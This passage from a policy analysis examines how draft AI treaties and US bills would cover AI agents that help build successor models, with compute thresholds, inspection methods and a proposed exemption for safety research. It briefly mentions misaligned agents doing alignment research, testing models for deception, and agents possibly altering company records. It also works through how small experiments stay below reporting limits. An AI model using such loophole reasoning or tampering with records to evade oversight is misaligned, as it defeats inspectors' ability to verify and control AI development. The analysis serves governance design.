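None of the cases counts as autonomous development of a successor, because people still choose the goals and make some of the decisions. This could remain true even if one company's agents wrote the code, ran the experiments, prepared the data and sped up the chips for the same new model, because the company could still point to the people who chose the research question and started the training run. An inspector would have to find out whether those people could realistically have decided otherwise. Rejected proposals, meeting minutes and staff interviews would be better evidence of this than signatures.

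The acceleration threshold cannot classify any single use of AI on its own because it depends on the developer's total pace. If a faster kernel sped up progress by 1%, a company already progressing at 1.5 times its baseline pace would stay well within the limit, but one at 1.99 times would cross it (1.99 × 1.01 ≈ 2.01). Inspectors would compare the company's successive models and would not need to examine the kernel.

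Whether the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applies depends on which model a company is building, not on how the company uses AI. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said at the launch that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement". The article uses that term in its narrow, fully automated sense. But the definition of superintelligence it quotes does not mention self-improvement. That definition covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. The summary from Sanders and Casar has a lower threshold, under which matching human performance is enough.

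The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI development is more likely to affect the six cases. It would stop the company from building the frontier successor, whoever wrote the training data. The summary does not define "advanced", so it is unclear whether the pause would also stop small experiments or work on a shared library. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The new agency would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage. It could therefore examine a model used only inside a company, but the company would not need approval for that use if "deployment" means release to outsiders.

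### Code for both products and training

It is unclear whether the direct-use rule applies to the shared library, because that depends on what the AI-written code does. Code that only makes error messages easier to read changes no model, but code that alters the order in which the training system reads its data may change every model the company trains with the library.

In chip software, a faster kernel ideally produces the same numbers as the old one in less time, so the finished model would be the same. AlphaEvolve's kernel looked like direct use because it was part of Gemini's training, but on a strict reading it made the training cheaper without changing the model. Negotiators would have to say whether direct use includes work that affects only the speed or cost of training.

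An inspector could get much of the relevant information from ordinary engineering records. The library's version history would show when each line changed, and the coding assistant's logs could show which lines it had suggested. Other records would list the programs that used each version. To check whether the new code affected the model, the inspector could have the company run the same short training job with the old and new versions and compare the results.

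Neither case would normally break MIRI's draft treaty, but officials might still see the code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require a developer to submit all its training code before a run above 10²² FLOP. Officials would also approve in advance a set of small changes that engineers could make during the run, and the developer would have to report each one. If the engineer updated the shared library halfway through, the developer would have to show that the update was one of the approved changes.

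The draft restricts the design of more efficient AI chips but does not mention software that makes existing chips faster. Such software also leaves the training limits unchanged, because they are set in operations, not hours. Scher and his co-authors calculate that 16 H100 chips working at half their maximum speed would perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. If a better kernel raised that to 60%, the job would take 6.1 days but still count as 10²² FLOP. The same chips could then do about 60 such jobs a year instead of 50.

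The wording on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is more likely to cover the kernel. It restricts improvements to the methods used to create frontier models if those improvements raise "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". It might therefore also cover a kernel used only to serve customers, although a government that mainly feared self-improvement would have little reason to restrict one.

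### A thousand small experiments

Each of the 1,000 experiments uses 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²² FLOP at which MIRI's draft requires developers to report a training run. Together they use 10²³ FLOP, ten times that level. The draft has no clause that adds separate runs together, so if the experiments count as separate runs, its computing limits require neither a report nor approval. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website also leaves every run below 10²² FLOP without oversight.

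MIRI's definition of a training run could lead to a different answer because it includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings that developers fix before training, such as how far each error shifts the model's parameters. If the agents train the same small model 1,000 times with different settings, officials could reasonably count the whole search as one run of 10²³ FLOP, which would need approval. Their case would be much weaker if the agents tested 1,000 different network designs. The draft does not specify how many trials make a search "large-scale".

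The total also equals the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training a model that predates the treaty. If the agents are modifying such a model, the experiments would be legal even when counted as a single run, provided that officials approved them, but one more experiment would put the total over the limit.

The research restrictions apply to experiments of any size, but they depend on what the experiments might discover. For example, agents might test which order of training examples lets a model learn fastest. MIRI's Article VIII restricts research that would "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed for general-purpose AI, but nobody knows before the agents start whether the best order will save 2% or 80%. Officials would classify the project too late if they waited for the result, but classifying projects by topic would restrict many that found nothing important.

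The Beijing approval rule is unclear here because choosing a question may count as approving the project but perhaps not as assisting with it. The experiments also produce only very small models, which are unlikely to match the agents' abilities, but the results could help someone build a larger model that does.

Inspectors in a monitored data centre could observe this work quite well. At the speed that Scher and his co-authors assume, 16 H100s would need about an hour and three quarters per experiment, and a cluster of 1,600 would finish all 1,000 experiments in less than 18 hours. The software that assigns jobs to chips would record each experiment's start time, code and computing power.

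Inspectors could then repeat a random sample of the experiments to check that the records were accurate. If a tenth of the records were false, a sample of ten would include at least one false record about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a sample of 30 would do so about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). Repeating 30 experiments would take only 3% of the original computing power. Repeating them would confirm what the experiments computed, but inspectors would need the agents' logs to learn who designed the experiments.

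Negotiators could avoid disputes about which experiments belong together by limiting a developer's total training compute over a fixed period. The draft already requires each state to update its register of chips every 90 days, and developers could report their totals for the same period. But the total would include experiments that people designed. The limit would also have to be much higher than the present reporting level, which a large laboratory would pass every day, since about 120 H100s training all day would reach 10²² FLOP.

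### Training data for a successor

This is the only case that three of the definitions cover. One does so because producing training data is a standard example of direct use. The draft treaty and the Sanders–Casar bill cover it because the successor is a frontier model. Training the successor would take more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft treaty would forbid that even if people had written all the training data by hand.

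The draft is less clear about a smaller successor. Article II lists the generation and selection of data among the methods used to create frontier models, but Article VIII restricts research that improves training methods, not the routine use of existing ones. A company could therefore use a model to generate data by an existing method. But if training the successor took more than 10²² FLOP, the technique would have to be on the whitelist and officials would review the run before it started.

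For such a run, the draft gives officials supervised access to all the training data and requires a log of who has looked at it. Officials often could not tell from the text alone whether a model had written it, so they would need records of where it came from. They could, for example, compare digital fingerprints of the files the older model wrote with those of the files the training system read. A match would show that the older model's output had reached its successor. Saved scores and discarded examples would show how much influence the older model had as a grader.

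The work would also use a lot of inference compute. By a common approximation, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. A model that used 100 billion parameters for each token would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, and about as much again to read and grade them. The total is about 40 times the reporting level for training, but the draft sets no reporting level for inference.

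How the approval rule applied would depend on what people had checked. Someone might have approved the instructions for writing and grading the data, read a sample, or merely agreed to use whatever the model produced. An inspector could see from the company's records which of these had happened, but the Beijing statement does not say which would be enough.

### Whether to exempt safety research

Anthropic's experiment on using weak models to supervise stronger ones showed that agents can already do useful safety research. The same kind of method could also help a company train more capable models on problems that people cannot answer reliably.

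The direct-use rule would cover the agents' experiments whatever their goal, and the Sanders–Casar summary lists no exemption for them. Article IV of MIRI's draft lets officials make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, even for supervised training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website requires a two-thirds vote of the treaty's council for such an exception. But these exceptions concern the computing limits, and neither version of Article VIII exempts safety research that also improves training methods.

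Testing and monitoring have the strongest case for an exemption because, as Ball argues, companies rely on AI to watch their agents. An agent that tests a model for deception measures the model but does not by itself make it more capable. A company could later use the same test to score the model during training, but inspectors could treat that as a separate use.

Scher and his co-authors doubt that anyone should rely on automated alignment research to make superintelligence safe. They noted in 2025 that AI companies had published no detailed plans for this research and that OpenAI had disbanded the team it created for it. The early systems doing the research might also be misaligned, and people would then have to get useful work from agents they could not trust. These are good reasons not to continue towards superintelligence on the promise that agents will make it safe later. They are weaker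 reasons to oppose a limited exemption for agents that study existing models, if people can check the results.

An exemption based only on stated purpose would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would have to infer a company's intentions. It would be better to consider results as well. A company could file a research plan before the agents start, and outside evaluators could test the model for safety and general ability before and after training.

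Suppose the agents' training method reduces deceptive answers from 20 per 1,000 to 5 and raises the model's score on an unpublished programming test from 60 to 61. Officials could reasonably accept this as safety research with a small side effect. If the programming score rose to 75, they could keep the method out of larger models until they had studied it further. The cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, but a company and an inspector could both tell whether a result exceeded it.

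The tests could miss a method that has little effect on a small model but a much larger one on a frontier model, and Anthropic's result did not transfer cleanly to full scale. Evaluators would need to test again if the company used the method in its next model. Under Article XIII of MIRI's draft, officials could already require evaluations of models trained within its limits, but they would use the results to revise the treaty's thresholds, not to judge individual safety projects.

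An exemption for testing and monitoring therefore seems workable, while new training methods would need case-by-case review. That review would slow some useful safety work and require evaluators who understood the research well enough to notice when a safety project had become mainly a way of making models more capable.

### A coding agent that a rival uses

The rival's use of the coding agent is direct, but the sale is indirect, and the seller may not know what the rival is building. The approval rule probably does not apply, because the rival's engineers direct the agent and decide whether to accept its work.

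Under MIRI's draft, the rival must obey the limits on training and research like any other developer. The seller might also break the treaty, because Article VIII forbids "providing controlled tools or chips" for banned research, but the draft does not specify whether a general coding agent is a controlled tool. If it is, the seller would have to know what its customers were researching. Otherwise, only the rival's government would be responsible for stopping the banned work.

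The companies may also be in different countries. The commentary on Article VIII describes a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and makes each state responsible for preventing the activity within its own jurisdiction. This principle would suit a coding agent sold abroad, but each government might have only part of the evidence. The seller would know who the customer was, how much it used the agent and perhaps what it asked for, while the rival would have the finished code and the training records. Inspectors could compare when the requests were made with when the rival's code changed, if both governments let them see the records.

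A seller can check who a customer is more easily than what it uses the AI for. A treaty could require sellers to verify their business customers and report heavy use by companies that train frontier models. Scher and his co-authors mention a stricter option, which is to block countries outside the treaty from accessing AI models over the internet. Either rule would affect unrelated work, since a rival's payroll department might use the same coding agent as its researchers. A reporting duty would let that work continue.

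### What each kind of evidence could show

Training records are the best evidence of how a developer made a particular model, because they include the code, data and computing power used. National laws could help governments obtain them. According to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require covered developers to provide materials on request, potentially including code, parameters and training data. But the records of a final training run may not include the earlier experiments that led to it, and they would identify AI-written work only if the developer had labelled it at the time.

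The amount of inference compute shows how much work agents could be doing, but not what the work is. If a laboratory's research staff suddenly used ten times as much inference compute, inspectors would have good reason to ask for the agents' instructions and logs. The instructions and logs would reveal the purpose of the work, along with many of the company's secrets. Scher and his co-authors warn that checking for permitted use could become more expensive, or even impossible, as models improve.

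Chip monitoring can show where computing power is and roughly what kind of work it does, but only once the chips have been found. Scher and his co-authors think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Nuclear inspections offer a partial model for monitoring declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Similar equipment in a data centre could show whether anyone had moved or reconnected the chips, but not whether a chip was running a customer's payment software or an experiment on training methods.

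Chips could eventually report on their own use. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms secure enough to use with a rival government that might try to break them but feared being caught. Scher and his co-authors cited this estimate more than a year later but had seen no significant progress, so they would keep inspectors on site at first. Their draft also allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. This would make the treaty easier for governments to accept, but would give rivals less evidence about the sites they were most likely to suspect.

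Embedded evaluators could observe how people and agents work together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already posts two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. In an AI laboratory, evaluators could attend planning meetings, watch employees review the agents' work and ask why they rejected a proposal. Their observations would be the most useful evidence for a rule about human approval or autonomous development. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn a great deal when a company cooperates. But evaluators working for a treaty would have to share their findings with a rival government, and companies would be much more likely to resist that.

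Whistleblowers can report work missing from the official records, or say that staff approve changes without reading them. MIRI's draft would protect contractors, suppliers and public officials as well as employees, and let them report anonymously. A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, for which the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each state would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. A whistleblower may be mistaken or know only part of a project, so inspectors would still need logs or other records to confirm the report.

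Inspectors would usually arrive after the work was over. Under the draft, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself, but 1,600 H100s could finish the 1,000 small experiments in less than 18 hours. The evidence would then be mainly the records the company made at the time, so the company would need to store them where neither its staff nor its agents could change them.
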